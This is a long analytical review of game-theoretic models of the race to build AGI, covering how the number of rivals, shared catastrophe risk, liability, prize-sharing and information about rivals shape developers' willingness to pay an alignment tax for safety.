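*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the split between safety and speed. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

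In the model, a firm can also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical value. Firms still race above that number, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value.

A simple example shows how this can happen, though its rules and numbers are not the paper's. Let winning be worth 1, losing 0 and doom −4. A firm's chance of winning is the square of its speed divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Only the winner can cause doom. If it spent everything on speed, the risk is 40 percent, and the risk falls in proportion as it moves resources to safety. With n equal firms, the equilibrium risk D satisfies

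2(1 − 1/n)(1 − D) = 5D

The left side is what a firm gains from slightly more speed, and the right side is what the extra danger costs it.

| Firms | Share spent on safety | Risk of doom | Expected value of achieving AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 17% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 47% | 21% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 39% | 24% | −0.21 |
| 10 | 34% | 26% | −0.32 |

The value of winning turns negative, at −0.05, when there are three firms. Each would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0, but no firm can bring that about alone. If a rival gets there first, a firm faces the same risk of doom without the prize, an outcome worth −0.84, so it is still better off winning. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She says that doom would also affect firms that had stayed out of the race, so they may as well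 take part and hope to win.

However many firms join the race in this example, they still spend at least 29 percent of their compute on safety. A firm can therefore have a large break-even tax even when it expects to regret what it is racing for, but spending that much on safety doesn't make the race worth running.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to spend more on both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That could fail if the limit still left too many firms.

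A credible promise can also raise the alignment tax a firm is willing to accept. If a firm convincingly commits to more safety and slower progress, its competitors slow down in response, so it loses less ground than it would if they ignored the commitment. The same applies to a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. The break-even calculations above hold the rival's choice fixed, so they understate the tax a firm would accept if its restraint were visible and hard to reverse.

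These models also assume that all spending on safety reduces speed. In Gan's baseline scenario, a laboratory can instead take the compute for safety from what it uses to serve customers. If it does most of the extra safety work early, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. A laboratory could therefore get most of this safety without giving up any of its lead.

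### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same in theirs. Polborn, one of those colleagues, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrain a technology. Looser restraints make a player stronger, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, because anyone with tighter restraints than the least restrained player could loosen them to that player's level and become stronger without adding any risk.

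In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. The decisiveness of the contest depends on a parameter α, unrelated to the one above. At α = 3, a player 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. At α = 30, it wins 95 percent of the time. These are the probabilities of catastrophe from Polborn's formula:

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
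|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which no player is cautious, because one player's caution achieves nothing if the others have none.

The models give different results for the effect of adding rivals, largely because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In the three-firm example, as in the 2013 model, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. In Polborn's model, a careless player endangers everyone even if it loses. Extra rivals don't reduce that danger, but they make a small gain in strength less likely to decide the contest. Polborn's result holds as long as the value of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe.

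Merging laboratories should make the race safer if AI systems are dangerous mainly after their owner has won, but merging them down to two could make it more dangerous if any laboratory's system could cause a catastrophe during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies competitive pressure during a takeoff lasting months, which a later section covers.

In Polborn's example, if researchers halve the danger at every level of restraint, the players loosen their restraints until the probability of catastrophe is back where it was, unless they reach the loosest level possible first. Short of that limit, technical safety work gives the players stronger technology at the same risk.

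### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make a firm more willing to delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms whose systems may be unsafe. Each can deploy immediately or spend one period testing first, so the tax is the delay. With the whole market to itself, a firm earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays a liability L if its system turns out to be unsafe. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one. If only one firm deploys early and its system is safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives, with k = 1 being winner-take-all.

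Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and L is 5. A firm that deploys early expects 0.8 in profit and 1.0 in liability in the first period, so it loses 0.2 on average. If tests are perfect, a firm without rivals waits.

A firm with a rival also has to consider its later market share. Deploying early raises that share from one half to k if both systems are safe. The probability that both are safe is 72 percent if the correlation between their risks is one half. If the two periods count equally, the expected gain is 0.72 × (k − ½). This gain has to offset the first-period loss of 0.2, or 0.1 if the rival also deploys early and takes half the market.

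At k = 0.6, the gain is 0.07 and both firms wait. At k = 0.8, it is 0.22 and both rush. At k = 0.7, it is 0.14, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call this case a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". A promise to wait could be enough to prevent the race if the rival believed it.

The break-even tax can be expressed as a level of risk. With the same liability and correlation, a firm on its own accepts the delay if the chance that its system is unsafe is above 17 percent. As k approaches 1, that threshold rises to 22 percent if the firm expects its rival to wait and 27 percent if it expects its rival to rush.

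Firms have the opposite incentive, to wait, when one can learn a lot from the other's deployment. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, so that both systems are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 25 percent. With k at 0.6, a firm that goes first loses 0.5 on average in the first period and earns 0.45 in the second. The other firm can watch, enter only if the system is safe, and expect to earn 0.30 without any risk, so each firm would rather the other went first.

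Competition may therefore lead both firms to wait, even when they would do better as a pair by deploying early. For example, if each firm's test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems and the tests err independently, waiting is worth about 0.11 to the two firms combined, compared with 0.25 for early deployment.

In their full model, Choi and colleagues find that firms race to the bottom when the danger is lower and wait too long when it is higher. When the danger is higher still, neither firm deploys early, with or without competition. Waiting too long reduces the firms' profits but isn't necessarily bad for everyone else. If society would bear most of a large harm, the best outcome is usually for both firms to test first.

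This incentive to wait depends on two assumptions that might not hold in a race for decisive strategic advantage. The waiting firm must survive its rival's failure, which the model ensures by letting firms withdraw unsafe systems after one period. There must also be something left for the firm that comes second. If k is close to 1 in the same example, going first is worth about 0.25 and waiting for the rival's result is worth almost nothing, so both firms deploy early.

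## Whether a catastrophe that hits everyone makes racers pay

A firm gains from letting its rival go first only if it would survive the rival's failure. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a failure that would harm the laggard as much as the leader. Researchers disagree about whether that prospect makes developers more careful. In one paper from May 2026, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when racers deploy, but in another from the same month, a large enough catastrophe gives even a selfish state a reason to hold back.

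### Why the cost of ruin cancels

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026, models the last stage of a race between two players to deploy AGI. A safe AGI is worth V, which fluctuates over time, and deploying it costs I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the player that deployed first (the leader) keeps a share 1 − S of V and the follower gets S. Winner-take-all means S = 0. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

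leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is higher. The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better whenever V is above

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π)

This is the preemption threshold, and D isn't in it. A player with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain by deploying, which requires V to be above

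V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Tan calls this the survival threshold, and calls the range between the two the "suicide region".

An example with invented numbers shows how wide the region can be. Suppose deployment costs 9, each player loses 900 if ruin occurs, the system is 90 percent safe, and the winner takes everything. The preemption threshold is then 10 and the survival threshold is 110. If AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 54 and the follower 90. Both would do better if nobody deployed, since each would get 0. But a player that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 54 than 90, so it deploys first. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the survival threshold to 210 but leaves the preemption threshold at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

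This result is bleak for the alignment tax, because in the model a player makes its system safer by waiting. Once V passes the preemption threshold, neither player will wait any longer, however large D is. Until then, only the cost of deployment holds them back, so if deployment were free, they would deploy as soon as AGI was worth anything.

The result depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys immediately, with an equally dangerous system. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration for granted. Waiting has a different payoff in nuclear deterrence, which the paper uses as a comparison. If neither state strikes first, peace holds and each gets about 0. The threshold for striking is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 110 with the same numbers and rises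 with D. Similarly, a player that could confirm its rival was far from deploying would go back to the survival threshold.

### When each player thinks it is the safer one

The cost of ruin also stops cancelling if the two systems differ in safety. Suppose a player believes its own system is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. In a winner-take-all race, leading is better than following by

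π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If the player thinks its own system is 90 percent safe and its rival's 80 percent, the premium in the example is 90, ten times the cost of deployment. The player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because it expects to prevent something worse. The more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan says Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have justified entering the race in roughly this way.

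The same formula implies that a larger D can also encourage caution, though the paper doesn't develop this. A player that believes its rival is safer has a negative premium, so a larger D makes it hold back. D also affects whether a player pays a tax to raise its own safety, because paying changes π_self without changing π_rival. Nobody has that option in Tan's model, because both systems become safer at the same rate and the players choose only when to deploy.

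Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident short of ruin, won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. An accident would make players raise their estimates of D, which cancels out, and players who thought they were safer than their rivals would speed up. But an accident could also lower their estimates of π, which doesn't cancel out. If confidence in the systems fell from 90 percent to 50 percent, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 10 to 18. The players would wait somewhat longer, but not nearly long enough for deployment to be worthwhile.

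### Liability and prize-sharing

The paper proposes two remedies, one for each side of the payoff. The first is a private liability that only the leader pays. It adds a cost to the leader's payoff and nothing to the follower's, so it can't cancel, and the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π) × liability)/((1 − 2S)π)

Tan compares this with a planner who cares about both players. The planner counts ruin twice, because it strikes both, and waits until V reaches (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, or 210 in the example. To make a winner-take-all racer wait that long, the liability has to be 2D, which is 1,800 in the example and more than eight times what the AGI would be worth at the time. If D is the loss from global ruin, no company or state could post such a sum, as Tan acknowledges. The rule is more useful for accidents that people would survive. A smaller liability still delays deployment.

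Nobody could collect after a true catastrophe, so the leader would have to post the money in advance, in a bond or escrow account. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. This design needs much less money than the formula implies, because under the formula the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens a tenth of the time. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of only 2(1 − π)D, or 180, would deter the leader just as much.

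The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied. The follower's share has to reach

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example this is about 48 percent. Smaller shares help surprisingly little. Giving the follower 10 percent raises the preemption threshold from 10 to only 12.5, and giving the follower 40 percent raises the threshold to 50. Most of the benefit comes as the split approaches equality, when a player gains almost nothing by being first.

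Sharing, unlike liability, also stops players from deploying at an expected loss out of fear of the rival. Under the full liability of 1,800, a leader that deploys at V = 210 still expects to lose 90, but it deploys because it would also lose 90 by following. With a 48 percent share, both players expect exactly 0 at that point. Tan recommends using sharing and liability together, since a player that expects total dominance might regard a forfeited deposit as a fair price.

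### When holding back is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose how safe to make their own system. A state that "pauses" sets its safety, s, at 1, while one that "races" sets it at 0.85, so its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

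A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, and W = 1 is winner-take-all. State i's expected utility is

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

where s_j is its rival's safety. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's position. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as in the break-even calculation, and σ again measures how much luck matters.

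Each state pauses if C is above a threshold that depends on what the other does. Let P be the frontrunner's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The thresholds are:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Laggard | W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

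With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they come to:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level states | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 | any C | any C |
| Laggard, 0.3 behind | 3.93 | 17.8 |

Two level states therefore both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If a catastrophe is more than 8.86 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those two ratios, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, which they call Trust.

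A lead of 0.3 is twice the advantage a state gets from racing, and it gives the frontrunner a 95 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state that far ahead has so little to gain from racing that it pauses even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 percent to 18 percent, so it still races if C is below 3.93. This is the fourth world, Subversion, in which the overall chance of catastrophe is a little under 3 percent. The laggard's other threshold, 17.8, doesn't matter here because the frontrunner doesn't race.

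The thresholds fall when less is at stake or luck matters more. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for level states to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2, with W back at 1, lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16. Making the race more decisive raises them, but by very different amounts. At σ = 0.05, a level state facing a racing rival needs C to be above 53, and this threshold grows without limit as σ shrinks. If the rival pauses, the threshold never rises above 2.33. So as luck disappears, only the state facing a racing rival ends up in the same position as Tan's players.

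### A pause that still has a winner

When both states pause in the paper's model, one of them still wins the prize, and does so safely. In the terms of the break-even calculation, each accepts an alignment tax of 1.5σ (0.15 divided by 0.1) to remove a 15 percent risk. The model is therefore better evidence about the alignment tax than about a moratorium on superintelligence, although the paper presents its result as a case for one.

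A moratorium is harder to sustain than an agreement to proceed safely, because nobody gets the prize. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, models a moratorium between two sides. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. If only one builds it, that side is sure to finish first but may cause doom. If doom is D times as bad as winning is good, the moratorium is stable when the chance of doom is above 1/(1 + D). That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. At Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent chance of doom, D must be above 5.67 for a moratorium to be stable, but only above 2.33 for an agreement to proceed safely, even in a fully decisive race.

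The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the post's formula, Ash is right only about people with a D of 1 or less, who think doom is no worse than winning is good. They would need at least a 50 percent chance of doom to prefer the agreement. One reader pointed out that some people may hold this view. Winning could mean using the resources of the universe for one's own values, and an individual leader might hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save them.

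### A dilemma that turns into a problem of trust

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, had already found both kinds of race in one model. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c.

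| Own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival stays at baseline, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which accelerating is better whatever the rival does, although both countries may end up worse off than if both had stayed at baseline. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, and a country matches whatever it expects the other to do. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 0.25. For that prize, the dividing line can't be higher than 0.5, even if accelerating guarantees victory.

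If its rival accelerates, c is in both of a country's payoffs and cancels, just as ruin does in Tan's model, so the country accelerates however large c is. Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful result than Tan because they also consider a rival that holds back. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe countries that haven't yet started racing, but c cancels in their model too.

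Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game doesn't end the race, but more things can then end it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call coordination games of this kind stag hunts and note that they are easier to solve. Anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, and in a stag hunt mutual trust can be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

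*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse, but adding an accumulating risk to both sides could create the conditions for cooperation.

### The break-even tax when disaster is worse than losing

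The break-even calculation at the start assigned both losing and disaster a value of 0. To model a shared catastrophe, suppose a disaster causes every developer a loss of D, where the prize is worth 1. D plays the same role as Roussel and colleagues' C. As before, a careless winner causes a disaster with probability q, accepting the tax τ removes that danger, and a loser's system does no harm.

Suppose first that the rival is careful. Losing to it is then worth 0. A developer that skips safety and wins gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −D with probability q, an average of 1 − q(1 + D). It pays the tax if

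P(Δ − τ) ≥ (1 − q(1 + D))P(Δ)

Here Δ is the developer's lead before its own tax, with the rival's tax already counted. If q(1 + D) is 1 or more, a careless win is worth no more to the developer than losing, so it will accept a tax of any size. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, that starts at D = 9, which is also where the forum post's agreement becomes stable.

If the rival is careless, losing to it is worth −qD, because its victory may also end in disaster. Skipping safety is worth (1 − q)P(Δ) − qD. Paying is worth (1 + qD)P(Δ − τ) − qD. The −qD at the end of both expressions cancels, as in Tan's model, but D doesn't disappear. A careful developer that wins has also prevented a careless rival from winning, and that is worth another qD. This is the saviour premium again, and here a developer can earn it only by being careful. It pays if

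P(Δ − τ) ≥ P(Δ)(1 − q)/(1 + qD)

For level rivals, these are the break-even taxes:

| D | Careful rival, q = 10% | Careless rival, q = 10% | Careful rival, q = 1% | Careless rival, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ | 0.20σ | 0.02σ | 0.02σ |
| 1 | 0.41σ | 0.37σ | 0.04σ | 0.04σ |
| 9 | any tax | 1.17σ | 0.20σ | 0.18σ |
| 99 | any tax | 3.15σ | any tax | 1.11σ |

At q = 10 percent and D = 9, a developer facing an equally matched careless rival will accept an alignment tax almost six times as large as it would if disaster were no worse than losing. A developer 2σ ahead of a careless rival will accept a tax of 2.33σ, more than its whole lead, instead of 0.66σ. A shared catastrophe also makes a developer more careful when it is behind, and one that is 2σ behind will accept 0.82σ instead of 0.12σ.

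The tax rises slowly against a careless rival, though. Once D is large, a disaster ten times worse adds only about 2.3σ. Since every figure in that column is a multiple of σ, the tax between level rivals falls to zero as the race becomes fully decisive, for any finite D. A developer with D at 99 and q at 10 percent will give up about three months for safety if σ is one month, but only about three days if σ is one day.

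The result is different when the rival is careful. In a fully decisive race, a developer that cheats on an equally matched, careful rival is certain to win. Cheating is worth 1 − q(1 + D) to it, and staying careful is worth one half. Two equally matched developers can therefore sustain any tax they both face if q(1 + D) is at least one half. This requires a chance of disaster, q, of at least 50 percent if disaster is no worse than losing (D = 0), 5 percent if D = 9, and 0.5 percent if D = 99.

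Applied to the alignment tax, Tan's result holds in a fully decisive race for a developer that expects its rival to be careless. However bad the catastrophe would be, a leader then gives up no more than its lead, and a level or trailing developer gives up nothing. The size of the catastrophe does matter if luck affects who wins or if the developer expects its rival to be careful.

### Whose carelessness counts

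That conclusion is based on the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. If a careless loser can also cause a disaster, the answer depends on how much danger a second careless developer adds.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the risk of a shared catastrophe gives a developer facing a careless rival no extra reason to accept an alignment tax. The model assumes that one country's haste is enough to cause all of the expected harm, so the developer can't make the world safer by being careful. Its break-even tax is therefore zero for any D, even if the race isn't decisive. Abraham and colleagues note that changing this assumption could change their results.

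At the other extreme, each careless developer might add its own independent 10 percent risk, whoever wins. A developer level with a careless rival could then cut the total risk from 19 percent to 10 percent by paying the tax. With D at 9, or any value of at least 4.5, it would pay any tax, even one that guaranteed defeat. In the discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the author similarly argues that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, then at high enough levels of risk each side does best not to build, even if the other does.

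The argument "if we don't build it, they will" therefore depends on how the risks combine as well as on what the rival does. If the rival's unsafe project would doom everyone anyway, restraint achieves nothing, but if each project carries a separate risk of catastrophe, abstaining removes one of those risks. Real projects probably fall somewhere in between, because they use similar methods and could share flaws, but one could have an accident without the others having one.

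### How bad the people in charge think it would be

In all these models, developers act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They point to two documents from 2023: an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In American polls that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 61 percent thought it posed risks to humanity. Governments followed with President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a declaration signed by 28 countries at Bletchley Park, and a network of national safety institutes.

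This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, has risen. The polls mostly measure whether people think a catastrophe could happen, and they don't show what the people in charge believe. The same advances that make AI look more dangerous also make winning look more valuable. The political part of the list ends in 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

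TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Trump administration that was sceptical of a loss of control and, according to current and former White House insiders, saw losing the technological lead to China as the bigger danger. In the model, a government with that view has a low C and a high W, which puts level states in Preemption. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, saw the effect of W in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive US response.

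*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, concedes that the major powers don't seem to have crossed the threshold. Their investment and rhetoric suggest that they still expect to gain more by racing than they risk. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, has since reported that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Talks could help if the two countries are already in a coordination game, but we would also expect them from governments that want to look responsible while they race.

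The heads of AI companies have been more open about the danger. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Those estimates settle which value of q to use for them, but D is still unknown. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good would accept a tax of 0.37σ when racing an equally capable but careless rival, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would accept more than eight times that. Few leaders have said publicly how they compare the two.

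Even a large rise in D might not stop a race that has already begun. In *Nuclear fallacy*, the Lowy Institute's version of the argument, Tan describes the shared risk of extinction as a fixed condition that states learn to live with. The figures from Roussel and colleagues partly support this. Suppose two level states thought losing control would be as bad as winning is good, and then an accident convinced them it would be five times as bad. Each would now pause if it expected the other to, which neither would have done before. But a state that still expected its rival to race would keep racing too until its estimate of C passed 8.86. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models rivals that can watch each other and respond, likewise finds that a higher hazard favours pacing, but that both racing and pacing remain possible equilibria at intermediate levels.

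## Secrecy about rivals' progress

Developers can respond to a rival only if they know what it is doing, and a developer that is doing well has good reasons to hide its progress. In the 2013 model, where the highest score always won, the race was safest when nobody knew any team's capability, including their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the result and found that ignorance was still safest. Once developers know their own capabilities, though, whether it is safer for them to know their rival's too depends on how decisive the race is.

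### What rivals do when they can see the gap

The model has two developers and keeps the 2013 rules for capability, safety and enmity. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as in the break-even calculation. The measure of decisiveness, m, is 1/σ, where σ is a fraction of the time full safety takes. If full safety takes twelve months and m is 6, σ is two months.

Suppose both capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum. If a developer with a chance P of winning cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance rises by εP(1 − P)/σ. Weighing this against the extra danger, as in the 2013 model, gives

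s = σ/(1 − P)

Each developer therefore accepts a tax of σ divided by its own chance of losing, up to the cost of full safety. That rule gives these taxes:

| Lead | Leader's tax | Laggard's tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00σ | 2.00σ |
| 2σ | 2.89σ | 1.53σ |
| 5σ | 4.90σ | 1.26σ |
| 10σ | 9.04σ | 1.12σ |

These taxes are larger than those in the first break-even table because, in this model, a developer that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

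The effect of publishing capabilities depends on how far apart the developers turn out to be. If they are far apart, they compete less, and the leader spends most of its lead on safety. If they are level, each accepts only 2σ, which is close to nothing in a highly decisive race. A developer that knows only its own capability can't tell which situation it is in, so in a fully decisive race at full enmity, it gives up half its capability for safety even if its rival happens to be level.

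As luck starts to matter more, close rivals that can see each other's progress quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that developers that can't see each other's progress adjust more slowly. In the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. If full safety takes twelve months, public information is safer in that example once σ is more than two months.

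That crossover probably overstates how often publicity reduces risk, because the paper's formula for private information can set safety too low. A developer unsure of its rival's strength gains less from a small cut in safety than one with the same chance of winning against a known rival, so at full enmity its tax should be at least σ divided by its chance of losing. With m at 5 and µ at 1, a developer in the middle of the range has an even chance of winning and should choose a safety level of at least 40 percent, but the formula gives 37 percent. The formula seems to add luck to the rival's capability before the rival chooses its safety, instead of adding it to the final scores.

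Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa's secret nuclear programme set off no race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had progressed. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States was close behind and sped up, reaching orbit four months later. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries that know they are far behind don't try to catch up.

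These cases fit the model, but they provide much more evidence about how fast countries moved than about which precautions they dropped. Soviet bluffing may also have contributed as much to the missile race as secrecy did.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb and was putting less into safety relative to progress. Openness about capabilities may therefore be useful early in a race and dangerous near the end. Developers act on how decisive they believe the race is, so hype about rapid, certain progress can lower the alignment tax they accept even while luck still matters a great deal.

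### Leaving safety to the other side

So far, only the winner's precautions have counted. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which overall safety is a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's precautions and 1 − γ on the loser's. When nobody knows any capability, each developer's tax shrinks by a factor of

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

where η is enmity. At full enmity, if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each developer accepts half the tax it would otherwise accept. At an enmity of one half, it accepts three quarters.

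The reason is a form of moral hazard, or taking less care because others bear part of the harm, which the article calls a public-good effect. A developer that spends a month on safety loses the whole month in the race, but part of the benefit comes only if its rival wins. If the rivalry is bitter, the developer puts little or no value on that part.

Risk also rises because the loser's carelessness now matters, and the loser is usually the less capable developer, which tends to take fewer precautions. When enmity is below its maximum, the weakest developers may become more careful, since their precautions help even if they lose. Moderately capable developers then take the most risks, and they win more often than weak ones.

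Earlier, a developer facing a careless rival might accept any tax if each project carried its own separate danger. Each careless project then added to the total danger, and a disaster was much worse than losing. The result differs here because the two weights always sum to one, so giving the loser more weight makes the winner less responsible for the danger, and because at full enmity a disaster is no worse than losing. A loser's carelessness therefore lowers the acceptable tax most between rivals who fear defeat as much as disaster.

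### Stopping while the rival is watching

Developers in these models choose their precautions once, so they can't adjust them when they learn what a rival does next. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard λ depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends all profits. The alignment tax in this model is the growth a firm gives up by stopping.

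If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go past a certain point. Suppose the firms are level and one considers going further while its rival stands still. Its profit would grow at some proportional rate, and it would lose everything at the rate λ. The ceiling is the first moment when λ is at least as high as that growth rate:

∂ log π(t, t)/∂(own technology) ≤ λ(t)

where π(t, t) is a firm's profit when both have reached t. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to go on alone. Each can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither goes further.

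Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm in the race goes at least as far as a monopolist would. The monopolist's growth rate is that of a firm whose rival has made no progress.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's potential revenue grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology advances, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, the floor and the ceiling are both 1.0 units of time, by which point the chance of a disaster is 22 percent. If market share depends on relative technology, with a sensitivity of 1, the floor is 1.9, by which point the chance of a disaster is 44 percent, and the ceiling is 3.5, by which point it is 78 percent. Perfect information lets these firms stop, but in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both stop only at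 the ceiling.

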